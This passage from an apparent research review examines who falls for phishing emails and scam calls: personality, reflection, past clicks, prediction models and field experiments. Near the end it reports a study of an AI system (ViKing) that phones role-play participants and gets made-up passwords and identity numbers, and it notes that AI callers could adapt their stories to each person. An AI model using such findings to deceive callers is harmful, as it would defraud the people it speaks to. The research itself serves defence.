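Formisano, Gentile and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors*, give comparable figures for knowledge, education and confidence. The 1,086 participants, most of them Italian, each judged ten emails in a replica of an email program. On average, they recognised 72% of the phishing emails. This score had a correlation of 0.19 with computer knowledge, 0.16 with education and 0.11 with confidence, so each accounts for between 1% and 3.5% of the variation. Age had a higher correlation of 0.25,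 which accounts for about 6%. These shares can't be added together, because older participants had usually had more time to gain qualifications and experience.

These participants were looking for phishing, and knowledge may help less when someone is working through an inbox and has no reason to stop and apply it. At George Mason, staff in the engineering and science colleges were no less likely to click than staff elsewhere. The new employees in Tóth and colleagues' study had all passed a security test but still fell for a disproportionate share of the phishing emails.

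*Phishing in an Academic Community* reports an experiment in which students who said they understood what phishing was had clicked more than those who had only heard of it, and students who knew nothing about it had clicked least. The researchers asked about knowledge in a survey after the attack, by which time some students may have learned about phishing because they had fallen for it, so it seems unlikely that knowledge made them gullible. Students further into their degrees were less susceptible, but they were also older, so the difference is hard to attribute to education alone.

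Confidence has the weakest evidence of the three. People whose confidence comes from skill should do better, but people who are confident without being skilled may check less. A questionnaire that measures only how confident someone feels doesn't separate these groups, which may be why the correlation is so low.

### Personality and trust

Most personality research on phishing uses the Big Five traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Tornblad and colleagues cite one study in which phishing victims were more conscientious than other people, and another in which conscientious people were less susceptible because they relied less on quick judgments. They report similarly conflicting findings on extraversion and openness.

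Two larger studies, with about a thousand people each, disagree on whether extraversion matters and whether agreeable people are more or less susceptible. In Formisano and colleagues' data, agreeable people were slightly worse at recognising phishing (a correlation of −0.08) and emotionally stable people slightly better (0.06), while the other three traits, including extraversion, had no significant association. In the other study, reported by Staloch (2023), Sarno and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to classify emails. Extraverts did worse, and the more susceptible participants were less agreeable. The headline of Staloch's report, *Younger, more extroverted, and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable*, gets agreeableness backwards.

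In *Personality traits as predictors of vulnerability to persuasion*, the Big Five traits were also weak predictors of whether people thought they would comply with an online request. The study had 329 participants from Gulf states and 322 from the United Kingdom read 12 scenarios, half of which used a persuasion technique such as authority. The review *MORPHEUS* (2025) raises the possibility that personality affects how people process email and only indirectly affects whether they fall for it. If so, the same trait could make someone less likely to fall for one message but more likely to fall for another.

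More specific traits may predict compliance better than the Big Five. In *Gotcha behavioural validation of the gullibility scale*, 219 psychology students completed a gullibility questionnaire and received simulated phishing emails six weeks later. Those who clicked had scored significantly higher on average. This is among the best evidence for trait profiling, because the researchers measured the trait in advance and then recorded real behaviour. But the scores of those who clicked and those who didn't could still overlap a lot, and the participants all studied the same subject.

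Results for trust are also mixed. Tornblad and colleagues list several studies in which trusting people were more susceptible, but also one in which trust made no difference and only a general suspicion of other people offered protection. In another study, trust had a stronger effect when the recipient knew the apparent sender, which makes sense because a trusting person has more reason to act on a colleague's request than on a stranger's.

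A person's relationship with their employer may matter more than their personality. In a workplace simulation described in *Falling for phishing attempts* (2023), the strongest predictors of risky behaviour were a short time in the job, low job satisfaction and low loyalty. Accuracy in an email detection test predicted it only modestly. Length of service and job satisfaction change, so a single measurement would soon be out of date.

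### Reflective thinking and the Norwegian surveys

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people check their first thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. People who check their first answer to a puzzle might also check an email that looks right at first glance.

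Tjostheim (2022), in *Phishing, Data-Disclosure and The Cognitive Reflection Test*, asked national samples of 1,148, 1,405 and 1,290 people in Norway three cognitive reflection questions. Each correct answer was associated with 25% to 32% lower odds of being a victim. At 25%, if 18% of people with no correct answers were victims, about 8.5% of those with three would be. Tjostheim also asked respondents for permission to combine their earlier survey answers with their Facebook profiles. According to the paper's text, those who agreed were more susceptible, and the odds ratios suggest a two- to fourfold difference in odds, but the coding printed in the table implies the reverse. *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing* (2024) extends the work to five national surveys and again finds that reflective thinking and willingness to share data predict susceptibility.

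These associations look much stronger than most found in field experiments. But the three surveys in the 2022 paper counted people as victims if they reported identity theft or misuse of a payment card in the past year. Criminals can get card details from a hacked shop without the customer complying with anything, and someone can give a password to a scammer without ever realizing it. Tjostheim acknowledges that the surveys can't establish whether respondents fell for phishing or answered honestly.

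Careless answering could also produce part of the association. Suppose 5% of respondents tick boxes at random. About half of them will report card misuse, compared with about one in ten of everyone else, and most will get the reflection questions wrong. Unreflective people would then appear to be victims more often even if reflection had no effect on phishing. Random tickers would also agree to share their data about half the time, which could distort the data-sharing result too.

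Tests with hypothetical emails may distort the correlation between solving puzzles and sorting emails correctly. Both reward people who concentrate on an assigned task, which could strengthen the correlation. But telling people to look for phishing may make impulsive participants more careful and so weaken it. Tjostheim cites an experiment with fake QR codes in which more reflective people did better only if they didn't know what the study was about.

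The wider evidence on reflection is inconsistent. Several of the studies that Tornblad and colleagues cite found that reflective people were better at handling phishing, while one found them more susceptible. Tjostheim and Tornblad and colleagues also give opposite descriptions of what seems to be the same small experiment, on emails from companies where the participants had no account. Questionnaires about impulsivity have produced mixed results too. Sarno and colleagues found that impulsive people were worse at classifying emails, but Formisano and colleagues found no significant association, although people who called themselves impulsive answered faster.

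### Why the results conflict

Many of these studies were too small to detect the effects they looked for. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes an experiment in which 58 people judged 50 emails, and the correlations between personality and susceptibility ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. With 58 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, most studies of this size will find no significant correlation, and any significant positive correlation they do find will be at least 2.6 times the true one. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 reliably takes nearly 800 people.

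Researchers also tend to test many characteristics at once. Formisano and colleagues report 25 correlations, so we would expect about one to be significant by chance even if no characteristic mattered. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by 25 to allow for this gives 0.002. The p-values for age, education and computer knowledge are well below 0.002, but the p-value for agreeableness is 0.009.

For *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan*, Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen (2025) recruited 164 people through Facebook and Instagram and asked them to classify 43 emails. The odds of being susceptible were 0.39 times as high for women as for men, and also 0.39 times as high for people aged 17 to 24 as for older people. Both results contradict Baki and Verma's pooled estimates. Culture might explain the difference, but the gender estimate is imprecise (95%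 interval 0.21 to 0.74), and people who answer a survey on social media may not resemble the rest of the country.

Studies that seem to test the same characteristic may compare different things. Li and colleagues point out that one university experiment found no effect of "age" when it compared students in different years of their degrees, most of whom were between 18 and 21. That result doesn't rule out a large difference between people of 20 and people of 60.

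Which people are most susceptible can also depend on the lure. In a study of 158 people that Baki and Verma include, older people were most susceptible to emails that offered a favour in return for something, and younger people to emails about a scarce opportunity. Zhuo and colleagues also think that age groups may differ in the kind of phishing they fall for. An experiment that sends each person only one email therefore measures their response to that email, which may be a poor guide to how they would respond to another. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* gives this as a likely reason for the contradictory findings on personality.

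Click rates also depend on exposure, because people can only click on emails they open. Suppose Carla opens 90% of her emails and David opens 40%, and a phishing email would fool Carla 10% of the time once opened and David 20% of the time. Carla will click on 9% of these emails and David on 8%, so she looks more susceptible even though he is twice as easy to fool. Any characteristic that goes with reading more email, such as conscientiousness or an office job, can produce this effect. In *Phishing in Organizations*, shop and branch workers clicked more than staff who rarely used a computer, and the paper offers a similar explanation, that shop and branch jobs may involve more email.

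### What a profile can do

Profiling could still work by combining several weak predictors. If ten unrelated characteristics each had a correlation of 0.1 with susceptibility, together they would have a correlation of about 0.32, which is high enough to be of some use. Several teams have tried this. *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features*, for example, includes both demographic and personality factors.

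These characteristics overlap, and their effects depend on the lure. A profile can also easily become too broad. Formisano and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort participants into "aware" and "high-risk" users, but most people ended up in the high-risk group, so an employer couldn't use it to single out a minority for special protection.

A trait may be a statistically significant predictor of who clicks and still be nearly useless for picking out individuals. In an invented example, an employer gives 10,000 staff a personality test and then sends them all the same simulated phishing email. Of the 5,000 most agreeable people, 300 click (6%), and of the other 5,000, 250 click (5%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so agreeableness is a significant predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.21, even though the click rates differ by only one percentage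 point.

Suppose the employer had used the test to decide who should get extra protection. Of the 5,000 agreeable people it protected, 4,700 would not have clicked anyway, and 250 of the 550 clickers would have had no protection. Choosing 5,000 people by lottery would have covered about 275 clickers, so the test would have covered only 25 more. Given one person who had clicked and one who had not, an employer using agreeableness to guess which was the clicker would be right about 52% of the time.

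A much better profile would still make many mistakes. If it picked out the 1,000 people most at risk and they clicked at twice the average rate, 110 of them would click and 890 would not, while another 440 people outside the group would click. That might justify cheap, harmless measures such as more prominent warnings on the group's emails, but not denying people access to systems they need for their jobs, since the employer would be wrong about eight or nine times out of ten.

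An attacker who can easily email everyone has little reason to leave anyone out, so profiling recipients is mainly useful for choosing which lure to send each one. Age and gender seem to offer limited help with that choice. At George Mason, the helpdesk email worked better than the credit card email among both men and women, so an attacker who knew only recipients' gender would have chosen the helpdesk email for everyone.

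## Whether a past click predicts the next one

Employers that run phishing simulations already know who clicked on each email. Using that record costs nothing extra, and it reflects the behaviour they want to predict much more directly than a personality score does. At George Mason University, past clicks also mattered more than age or gender in predicting who would click.

The 17 campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed cover a much longer period, from June 2016 to February 2020. The university's 19,341 faculty and staff received 192,840 emails, or about ten each. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for people who hadn't, an odds ratio of about 2.5.

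### How many of the next clicks a past click finds

Doubling the risk sounds like a good basis for deciding whom to protect, but most people don't click on any given email, and together they produce a lot of clicks. Across all 17 campaigns the click rate was 12.47%. In a workforce of 10,000, that would mean 1,247 people clicking on one email, and the university's rates then give the results for the next:

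| Response to the last email | People | Click rate on the next email | Clicks on the next email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 1,247 | 20.04% | 250 |
| Did not click | 8,753 | 9.25% | 810 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10.6% | 1,060 |

People who clicked last time therefore produce 250 of the 1,060 new clicks, or about 24%. (The rate of 10.6% is lower than 12.47% because the overall figure also includes everyone's first email. The published rates imply that at least 28% of people clicked on that one.)

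An employer that gave extra protection to everyone who clicked last time would cover 12.5% of its staff and 24% of the next clicks, about twice the share of clicks it would cover by choosing the same number of people at random. But 997 of the 1,247 people it protected would not have clicked again anyway, and the people it left out would make 810 clicks. Even if the protection stopped all the previous clickers from clicking again, the next click rate would only fall from 10.6% to 8.1%. Given one person who clicks on the next email and one who doesn't, an employer that guessed which was which from their last results, and tossed a coin when those were the same, would be right about 56% of the time.

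Past reporting is a much better guide to future reporting. At the same university, 42.63% of people who had reported one simulated email also reported the next, compared with 4.11% of those who hadn't. The overall reporting rate was 5.62%, so people who reported the last email, about one in 18, would make 38% of the next reports. Tornblad and colleagues suggest using profiles to judge how reliable each person is as a sensor for phishing attacks, and past reports seem a promising place to start.

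### Repeat clickers

Responses to several emails should distinguish people better than a response to one. In *Avoiding the Hook*, Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues (2022) counted clicks per person at a Swiss university of applied sciences. They sent 288,000 emails, using 144 lures, to 31,940 students and staff over twelve weeks across two semesters. Nobody received more than twelve emails, and 11.01% of the emails drew a click.

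| Clicks per person | People | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,637 | 46% |
| One | 8,696 | 27% |
| Two | 4,977 | 16% |
| Three | 2,319 | 7% |
| Four or more | about 1,300 | 4% |

The people who clicked at least four times made up 4% of the participants but produced about 19% of the clicks. An employer who singled them out would probably include some who were just unlucky. If everyone had received twelve emails and had the same 11% chance of clicking on each, 3.5% would still have clicked four or more times. Only 0.09% would have clicked six or more times, but 0.64%, or 204 people, actually did. Some of this excess may be because different groups received different emails, and some groups' emails may have been harder to spot as phishing.

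Luck also affects who never clicks. The average participant received only nine emails, and if everyone had an 11% chance of clicking on each one, more than a third would click on none. Not clicking on any of nine emails is therefore weak evidence that someone is hard to deceive. This weakens the argument by Sutter and colleagues that, since nearly half the participants never clicked, there is no need to train everyone.

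*Not All Victims Are Created Equal* (Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, 2024) compared repeat clickers with other people at a university. Participants first completed a survey about their personality, knowledge of security and phishing, and use of technology. Over the next four weeks, the researchers sent them four phishing emails and four harmless control emails. The control emails are useful because someone who clicks on those too may simply act on most emails they receive.

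Repeat clickers spent less time working online than the comparison groups but checked their email more often. They also enjoyed effortful thinking less (a lower need for cognition) and believed more strongly that what happens to them depends on their own actions (a more internal locus of control). Their lower need for cognition fits the finding that reflective people tend to do better, and checking email often may just give a person more chances to click. The belief in personal control is harder to explain, but perhaps people who feel in charge of events are quicker to deal with a request themselves.

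These results need repeating in a larger sample. The study was exploratory and took place shortly after COVID-19 had ended in-person classes. Canham and colleagues think this timing probably affected the findings. Four phishing emails are also too few to identify repeat clickers reliably. If a random 20% of participants clicked on each email, 18% of all participants would click at least twice by chance.

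### Whether clicking changes the person

Some people may click repeatedly because their skills, habits or jobs make them consistently more susceptible. Alternatively, the click itself could change what a person does next, which economists call state dependence. Every click at Hydari and colleagues' university opened a page of teaching material, so the effect of a click there includes the effect of the page. The experience might make people more careful, or it might teach them that nothing bad happens when they click.

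Stable differences between people could explain the whole gap between 20% and 9%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees click on 40% of phishing emails, the other 900 click on 7%, and nothing changes these rates, including clicking itself. Then 40 people from the small group and 63 from the large one click on the first email. About 20 of those 103 people (20%) click on the next email, as do about 83 of the 897 who didn't click on the first (9%). These are almost exactly the university's rates.

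How an employer should respond depends on why past clicks predict later ones. If clicking once makes a person more likely to click again, preventing one click also prevents some later ones. If some people are consistently more likely to click than others, those people will probably need protection for as long as they hold the same jobs.

Comparing each employee with her own average, to remove stable differences between employees, gives misleading results with records this short. If someone clicked on exactly one of ten emails, the email after her click must be one she resisted, while one of the emails after a non-click may be the one she fell for. She therefore appears to have learned from her mistake even if every outcome was random. With this method, clicking appeared to reduce the chance of the next click by 8.8 percentage points at the university, a result Hydari and colleagues reject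 as an artefact.

Hydari and colleagues used weighting to account for each person's changing history. For every email, they estimated how likely the employee was to click given her job and the campaign. They then estimated it again after adding her record of clicks and reports, the number of emails she had received and the time since the last one. The first probability divided by the second gives a weight. Suppose people in similar jobs have a 12% chance of clicking on an email, but an employee with many past clicks has a 24% chance. If she clicks, her observation gets a weight of 12/24, or 0.5. If someone with a clean record and an 8% chance clicks, the weight is 12/8, or 1.5. The researchers multiplied these weights over successive emails and capped the most extreme results. In the weighted data, people who clicked and people who didn't should have similar recorded histories, so a later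 difference between them is easier to attribute to the click.

To deal with stable differences, they modelled each person's baseline. The model includes whether she clicked on her first email, how many emails she received, her department and job status, and the average characteristics of the campaigns she faced. The estimates vary a great deal with the adjustments:

| Adjustment | Estimated effect of a click on the chance of the next click |
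|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 percentage points |
| Weighting for past history | 9.8 points |
| Weighting and recorded baseline | 7.1 points |
| Individual baseline, without weighting | 1.4 points |

Adding the weights to the baseline raises the estimate from 1.4 to 7.1 points, apparently because the two models treat the baseline differently. The model that gives 1.4 includes an unobserved baseline for each employee as well as the recorded information. Standard software can't combine this with the weights, so the model that gives 7.1 uses only the recorded information. Any stable difference between employees that this information misses then looks like an effect of clicking. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 7.1 points as a plausible upper bound and 1.4 as a conservative lower one.

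The evidence supports the claim that stable differences between employees explain a substantial part of repeat clicking, and possibly nearly all of it. The researchers conclude that these differences explain most of it. That is clearly right at the lower bound, where the adjustment removes 88% of the original 11.6 points. At the upper bound, which comes from what they call their primary model, the adjustment removes only 39%, so most of the persistence would be an effect of clicking itself.

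Temporary circumstances could still bias both estimates. An employee who covers for an absent colleague for six months might click twice because she is overloaded the whole time. The click log doesn't record her workload, so the first click could seem to have caused the second.

Whatever the cause, the forecast for someone who clicked last time is still about 20%.

### When the next email resembles the last

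How well a past click predicts the next one also depends on how similar the two emails are. Hydari and colleagues coded each email for five cues: authority, urgency, a financial appeal, curiosity and a reference to something inside the university. They measured similarity as the number of cues two emails shared divided by the number of distinct cues across both. For example, if one email uses authority, urgency and an internal reference, and the next uses authority, urgency and curiosity, they share two of four cues, so their similarity is 0.5.

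In the weighted model with the recorded baseline, a click raised the chance of the next click by 4.1 percentage points when the emails shared no cues, 7.0 points at the average similarity of 0.475, and 11.1 points when the cues were identical. Because this model probably overstates the effect of clicking, the increase with similarity is more informative than the individual figures. It suggests that different people are susceptible partly to different kinds of email, as Ann is to emails about parcels and Ben to emails about pay in the invented example above.

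A past click predicted later clicking more strongly if the email had been urgent, or had looked like a routine transaction with a button to press, than if it had appealed to curiosity or authority. Hydari and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibility consists of separate weaknesses rather than a single trait.

That may well be true, but 17 emails are a small sample of lures. One researcher coded them and the others reviewed the codes. Two emails with the same cues could still differ in wording, subject and timing. If the pattern holds, an attacker that returns to someone with the kind of story that worked before will do better than the plain figure of 20%. Having no past clicks would also be less reassuring when an attacker can try a new kind of story each time.

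### The page people see after clicking

The university's teaching page varied between campaigns. Some versions marked the warning signs in the email or on the fake website. Some urged people to report suspicious messages, and some explained the emotions and mental shortcuts that the email had exploited. Using the same model as for similarity, Hydari and colleagues estimated how strongly a click was followed by another click after each design:

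| Teaching page | Increase in the chance of the next click |
|---|---|
| None of the coded features | 6.2 percentage points |
| Emotions and shortcuts explained | 1.3 points |
| Emotions and shortcuts explained, with an appeal to report | 0.1 points |
| All the coded features | −0.1 points |

The last two estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Marking the warning signs in the email was associated with slightly more repeat clicking, while marking those on the fake website was associated with less.

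If the page caused these differences, rewriting it would be an easy way to stop one click from leading to another. The evidence for that is weak, though, because nobody randomly assigned the pages. Each campaign paired one email with one page. The pages that explained emotions and shortcuts appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and clicks on those emails already had a weaker link with later clicking, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the page. A convincing test would randomly assign different pages to people who had clicked on the same email.

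People who clicked and then left the page within ten seconds, or let it time out, were 6.9 percentage points more likely to click next time than people who hadn't clicked. Surprisingly, the increase was larger, at 8.0 points, for those who stayed between 20 and 290 seconds. Hydari and colleagues think a friendly page with no penalty may embolden people by making a click seem safe. But the difference is only about one point, and people chose how long to stay. Those who read the page may also read more of their email, which would give them more chances to click.

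After a click, the chance of reporting the next email also rose by about 0.8 percentage points, as did the chance of reporting it without clicking. A person can become slightly more likely both to click and to report because they become less likely to ignore the email.

According to Hydari and colleagues, the university's security team wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking. The university imposed none, so the study could not test whether they would work. If repeat clicking comes mainly from stable features of a person's job, such as a constant flow of urgent requests, changing how those requests arrive may help more than punishing the person.

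### Models that combine many predictors

A past click, a survey answer and the wording of an email each give a little information, and a model can combine them. Researchers fit the model to cases with known outcomes to find which features went with clicking, then use those features to score new cases. A flexible model can fit its original examples well by matching chance patterns in them, so the important test is how well it predicts clicks for people or emails that weren't in those examples.

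Models built on surveys often look impressive before they are tested on new people. In an experiment by Wright and Marett (2010), which Hydari and colleagues summarise, 299 business students received a secret code for their course website. Several weeks later, an email from a fictitious database administrator asked them to send it, and 32% did. Six measures, including web experience, security knowledge and suspicion of other people, together explained 36.4% of the variation in who complied. That is far more than any single trait explains in most studies, but the figure describes how well the model fitted these students, and a model usually does worse on new ones.

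Sutter and colleagues tested a model on phishing emails it had not seen. The model sorted emails by the share of recipients who click, into easy (under 10%), medium (10% to 20%) and difficult (over 20%). It did not predict which recipients would click. Software measured some of the model's inputs, such as how readable the text was and whether its tone was positive. People supplied other inputs, including how closely the email related to the recipients' work or studies. A language model also converted the subject line into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

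The researchers divided the emails into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The best version put 68.5% of the emails in the right category. Of the 143 emails with a label, 83 were easy, so calling every email easy would have been right 58% of the time. The model classified only about 15 more emails correctly than this rule would have. The researchers also tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and the best of many attempts on so few emails tends to look more accurate than it really is.

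An urgent tone, relevance to the recipients' work or studies, and misspelled web addresses ranked as the most important features. The result for relevance fits NIST's findings about how well a story matches its readers. The result for urgency conflicts with Tóth and colleagues, who found no significant association. The ranking can't settle that disagreement, because it came from a simpler version of the model with an accuracy of 61%, three percentage points better than labelling every lure easy. All the lures went to people at one university within one year, so the test doesn't show how the model would do at a bank.

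*The Phishing Funnel Model* (Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2021) tried to predict what a particular person would do on a particular phishing website. The model divides the encounter into four stages: visiting the site, browsing it, considering it legitimate and intending to make a transaction. It uses information about the person, the threat and the security tool that is supposed to warn them. Separating the stages makes sense because what attracts someone to a site may not be what persuades them to enter their details.

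The researchers tested the model for 12 months in two organisations, with 1,278 employees and 49,373 encounters with phishing. It correctly predicted visits to the most serious threats 96% of the time and outperformed the competing models. This is much stronger evidence than a model's fit to a survey, and it suggests that information about the person is more useful when combined with information about the attack. But if 96% is the share of actual visits that the model predicted, it doesn't account for false alarms, because a model that predicted a visit every time would score 100%.

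Suppose people visit 50 of every 1,000 phishing sites they encounter. If a model predicts 48 of those visits but also wrongly predicts a visit in 10% of the other 950 cases, it would raise 143 alarms, about a third of them correct. That could still be good enough for showing an extra warning, which takes the reader a few seconds.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can be even more misleading when clicks are rare. In the workforce of 10,000 above, an employer who predicted that nobody would click on the next email would be right about 8,940 people, or 89%. An employer who predicted that only last time's clickers would click would be right about 8,193, or 82%. The second prediction is less accurate but more useful, because it identifies 250 of the people who click and the first identifies none. A vendor's claim of 90% accuracy therefore means little without the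 share of clickers the model identifies, the share of its warnings that are right, and the overall click rate.

Models that rely on past clicks also lack that data for new employees, who were especially susceptible at the company that Tóth and colleagues studied. An employer could give all new employees extra protection for their first few months without any model.

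## Phone calls by human and AI callers

A person who doubts an email can set it aside, check the sender's address or show it to a colleague, but on the phone there is no text to inspect and the caller is waiting for an answer. A caller can also fake the number shown on the screen (caller ID spoofing). Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, add that a caller can change someone's mood early in the conversation, which may affect how they respond to a later request for private data.

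A live caller can also answer doubts. In one call that Harris and colleagues recorded, a student asked why the caller needed his IP address (the number that identifies a computer on a network), then gave it anyway.

Criminals phone large organisations as well as private individuals. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a law firm's summary of research by Google, describes a summer 2026 campaign in which callers seeking ransoms targeted dozens of prominent US financial institutions.

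Researchers have studied scam calls much less than phishing emails, and their methods vary widely. Some phone people and ask for their real information. Others have participants act out a role with invented information, or play them a recording and ask what they would do. Compliance rates range from under 1% to 77%, mostly because researchers asked for different things and participants didn't always have something to lose.

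### A recorded message to 3,000 office phones

For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues called 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University over one working week, without the staff knowing about the study. An automatic dialler played one of ten versions of a recorded message, each to 300 numbers. The message told people to press 1 to continue and then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, an identity number that criminals can use for fraud. To protect people, the system recorded only whether they had pressed a key, not which one. It then told them about the study and asked whether the scam had convinced them.

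Most calls went to voicemail. Of the 3,000 people, 256 (8.5%) pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) entered at least one digit. Some said afterwards that they had entered a false number, so Tu and colleagues subtracted everyone who said the call hadn't convinced them. That left 111 people (3.7%) whom they call "possibly tricked". The least successful version of the call possibly tricked 1 person out of 300, and the most successful possibly tricked 31 out of 300.

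| Comparison | Possibly tricked | Significant after correcting for seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agency vs university department | 3 vs 39 of 600 | Yes |
| Washington vs toll-free number | 2 vs 12 of 300 | Yes |
| Male vs female synthetic voice | 2 vs 10 of 300 | No |
| No caller name vs department name on screen | 21 vs 31 of 300 | No |
| Synthetic vs human voice | 2 vs 6 of 300 | No |
| Indian vs American accent | 3 vs 6 of 300 | No |
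| Reward vs threat | 19 vs 23 of 600 | No |

The organization the caller claimed to represent made the largest difference. The tax calls threatened a lawsuit or offered an unclaimed refund, while the university calls claimed to be from an invented payroll office and were about withheld pay or a bonus. Most of those who explained why they doubted the tax calls said the tax agency wouldn't call like that, or that they already knew about such scams.

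The thirteenfold difference in the table overstates the effect of the story, though, because the tax calls showed a Washington number and the university calls showed a local one. One version of the tax threat also used a local number, and it tricked 6 of 300 people. The university threat that differed only in its story tricked 21. This 3.5-fold difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, and it agrees with the email studies in which a story worked better when it suited the recipient's workplace.

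The rate rose from 7.0% to 10.3% when the caller ID was spoofed to show a plausible department name, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.15 even before the correction). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes spoofed caller ID as a key factor with a significant effect. A familiar name may well help a scammer, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

The result also doesn't show that the voice is unimportant. With counts as low as 2 and 6, even a tripling of the success rate could fail to reach statistical significance. The tests of the toll-free number, the female voice and the human voice share the same comparison group, in which only two people were tricked. If that number was low by chance, all three features look more effective than they are.

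The university's journalism school noticed the calls less than three hours after they began and emailed its staff a warning within four and a half hours. It is fairly easy to warn a workplace about a recorded message that repeats the same story. An AI caller could tell each person a different story, so colleagues comparing notes might take longer to realize the calls are connected.

### Live callers and students who expected a scam

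Harris and colleagues used human callers because a recording can't respond to questions. They told students at the University of California, Irvine, that a scam call would come within three months, and then reached 186 of them. The callers used a real campus number and claimed to be from the registrar's office, the IT office or the parking service. Despite the warning, 58 students (31%) gave the callers the information they asked for.

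That figure depends heavily on what the callers asked for:

| Information | Students who gave it |
|---|---|
| Email address | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| Postal address | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| IP address | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Car registration number | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Social Security number | 1 of 58 (2%) |
| Driving licence number | 0 of 17 |

Most students' email addresses were already in a public campus directory, so giving one to a caller was hardly a mistake. Excluding the calls that asked for an email address, the overall rate falls to 18%. Asking for something riskier had a very large effect on compliance in this phone study, perhaps because a caller has to ask for the number out loud, but it had no clear effect in the email experiments that Sommestad and Karlzén pooled.

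Success also depended on the caller's cover story. Callers posing as the registrar's office got information from 44% of students and those posing as the IT office from 35%, but those posing as the parking service got it from only 6%. Part of this gap arose because the parking callers never asked for anything as harmless as an email address. After adjusting for the type of information requested, the odds of success were still about three times as high for the registrar and four times as high for the IT office as for the parking service, although the intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.6 and 1.1 to 15.6). Only 62% of the students who got the parking call owned a car or had access to one, so the story made no sense to many of the others.

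Students called one to two months after the warning complied about as often (30%) as those called two to three months after it (32%). The warning's effects either lasted or had worn off before the first calls. The study can't show which because it had no unwarned group.

The callers followed scripts, and the researchers counted a call as a failure if the student's questions forced the caller to depart significantly from the script. A con artist or an AI system would have kept talking, so the results probably understate what an adaptive caller could get from the same students.

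### Older adults and an invented government agency

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola et al., 2023) reports the most informative field experiment on who complies. Rush University in Chicago and the FINRA Foundation, which works on investor education, tested 644 people with an average age of 85.6. All were in a long-running study of ageing, so the researchers already had detailed measurements of their memory, reasoning, finances and wellbeing.

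In late 2021, the participants received letters, and in some cases emails, from a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" that did not exist. A live agent then phoned each of them up to twice, said there was suspicious activity on their file, and asked them to confirm their details. The researchers sorted the responses into three groups:

| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer or call in | 441 | 68.5% |
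| Engaged, but with scepticism | 97 | 15.1% |
| Engaged without scepticism | 106 | 16.4% |

The 16.4% who were unsceptical include people who raised no doubts but shared no personal information. About 12% of the participants shared personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The 68.5% who didn't engage may have been suspicious of unknown numbers or just out. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52% showed no scepticism. The agent's first attempt reached 125 people and the second reached another 61, so a caller who kept trying would presumably have reached more. An automated caller can keep trying at little cost. For such an attacker, the 52% may be more relevant than the 16.4%, although people who rarely answer the phone may also be harder to deceive when they do.

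Three measures differed between the groups:

- The unsceptical group had the lowest awareness of scams. On a seven-point scale, they scored 0.31 points worse than the sceptical group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.58) and 0.38 points worse than those who didn't engage (0.18 to 0.59).
- The sceptical group had the highest financial literacy. They answered 7.2 percentage points more of the questions correctly than the unsceptical group (1.2 to 13.3).
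- The sceptical group also had the highest cognitive scores, but the clear difference was with people who didn't engage (0.24 standard units, 0.01 to 0.48). Yu and colleagues suggest that people with severe cognitive impairment may be unable to engage with a caller at all.

When the researchers left out the 82 people with dementia, the unsceptical group still had the lowest scam awareness, but the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer significant. Depressive symptoms, loneliness, social networks, trust and wellbeing did not differ between the groups. The result for trust is surprising because one might expect a trusting person to believe a caller, but the evidence on trust and phishing emails is also mixed.

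Scam awareness is therefore the best candidate predictor here, but it isn't a strong one. Awareness scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, so a gap of 0.31 between sceptical and unsceptical participants leaves a lot of overlap. Someone using the scores to tell a sceptical person from an unsceptical one would be right about 61% of the time. The equivalent figure for predicting the next click from the last one at Hydari and colleagues' university was 56%, though the two outcomes are very different.

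The study had no younger participants, so it doesn't show that older people are easier to deceive by phone. They do seem to face more scam attempts. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a US poll, people aged 60 or over were more likely than younger adults to report daily attempts. An age group that gets more scam calls will have more victims even if its members are no more susceptible.

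Yu and colleagues think the real danger is greater than they measured, because their agent applied no pressure and represented an agency nobody had heard of. Their participants were also unusually well educated, with an average of 16 years of schooling. All of this seems reasonable, but we can't tell from it how much greater the danger is.

### An AI caller in a role-play

In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested ViKing, an AI system that holds phone conversations without human help. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant took three calls. Two were harmless, and in the other the AI tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number. All of this information was made up. Participants did not know that the callers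 were AI or that one of them had bad intentions.

The researchers ran the experiment four times, with a stronger warning each time:

| Instructions to the secretary | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
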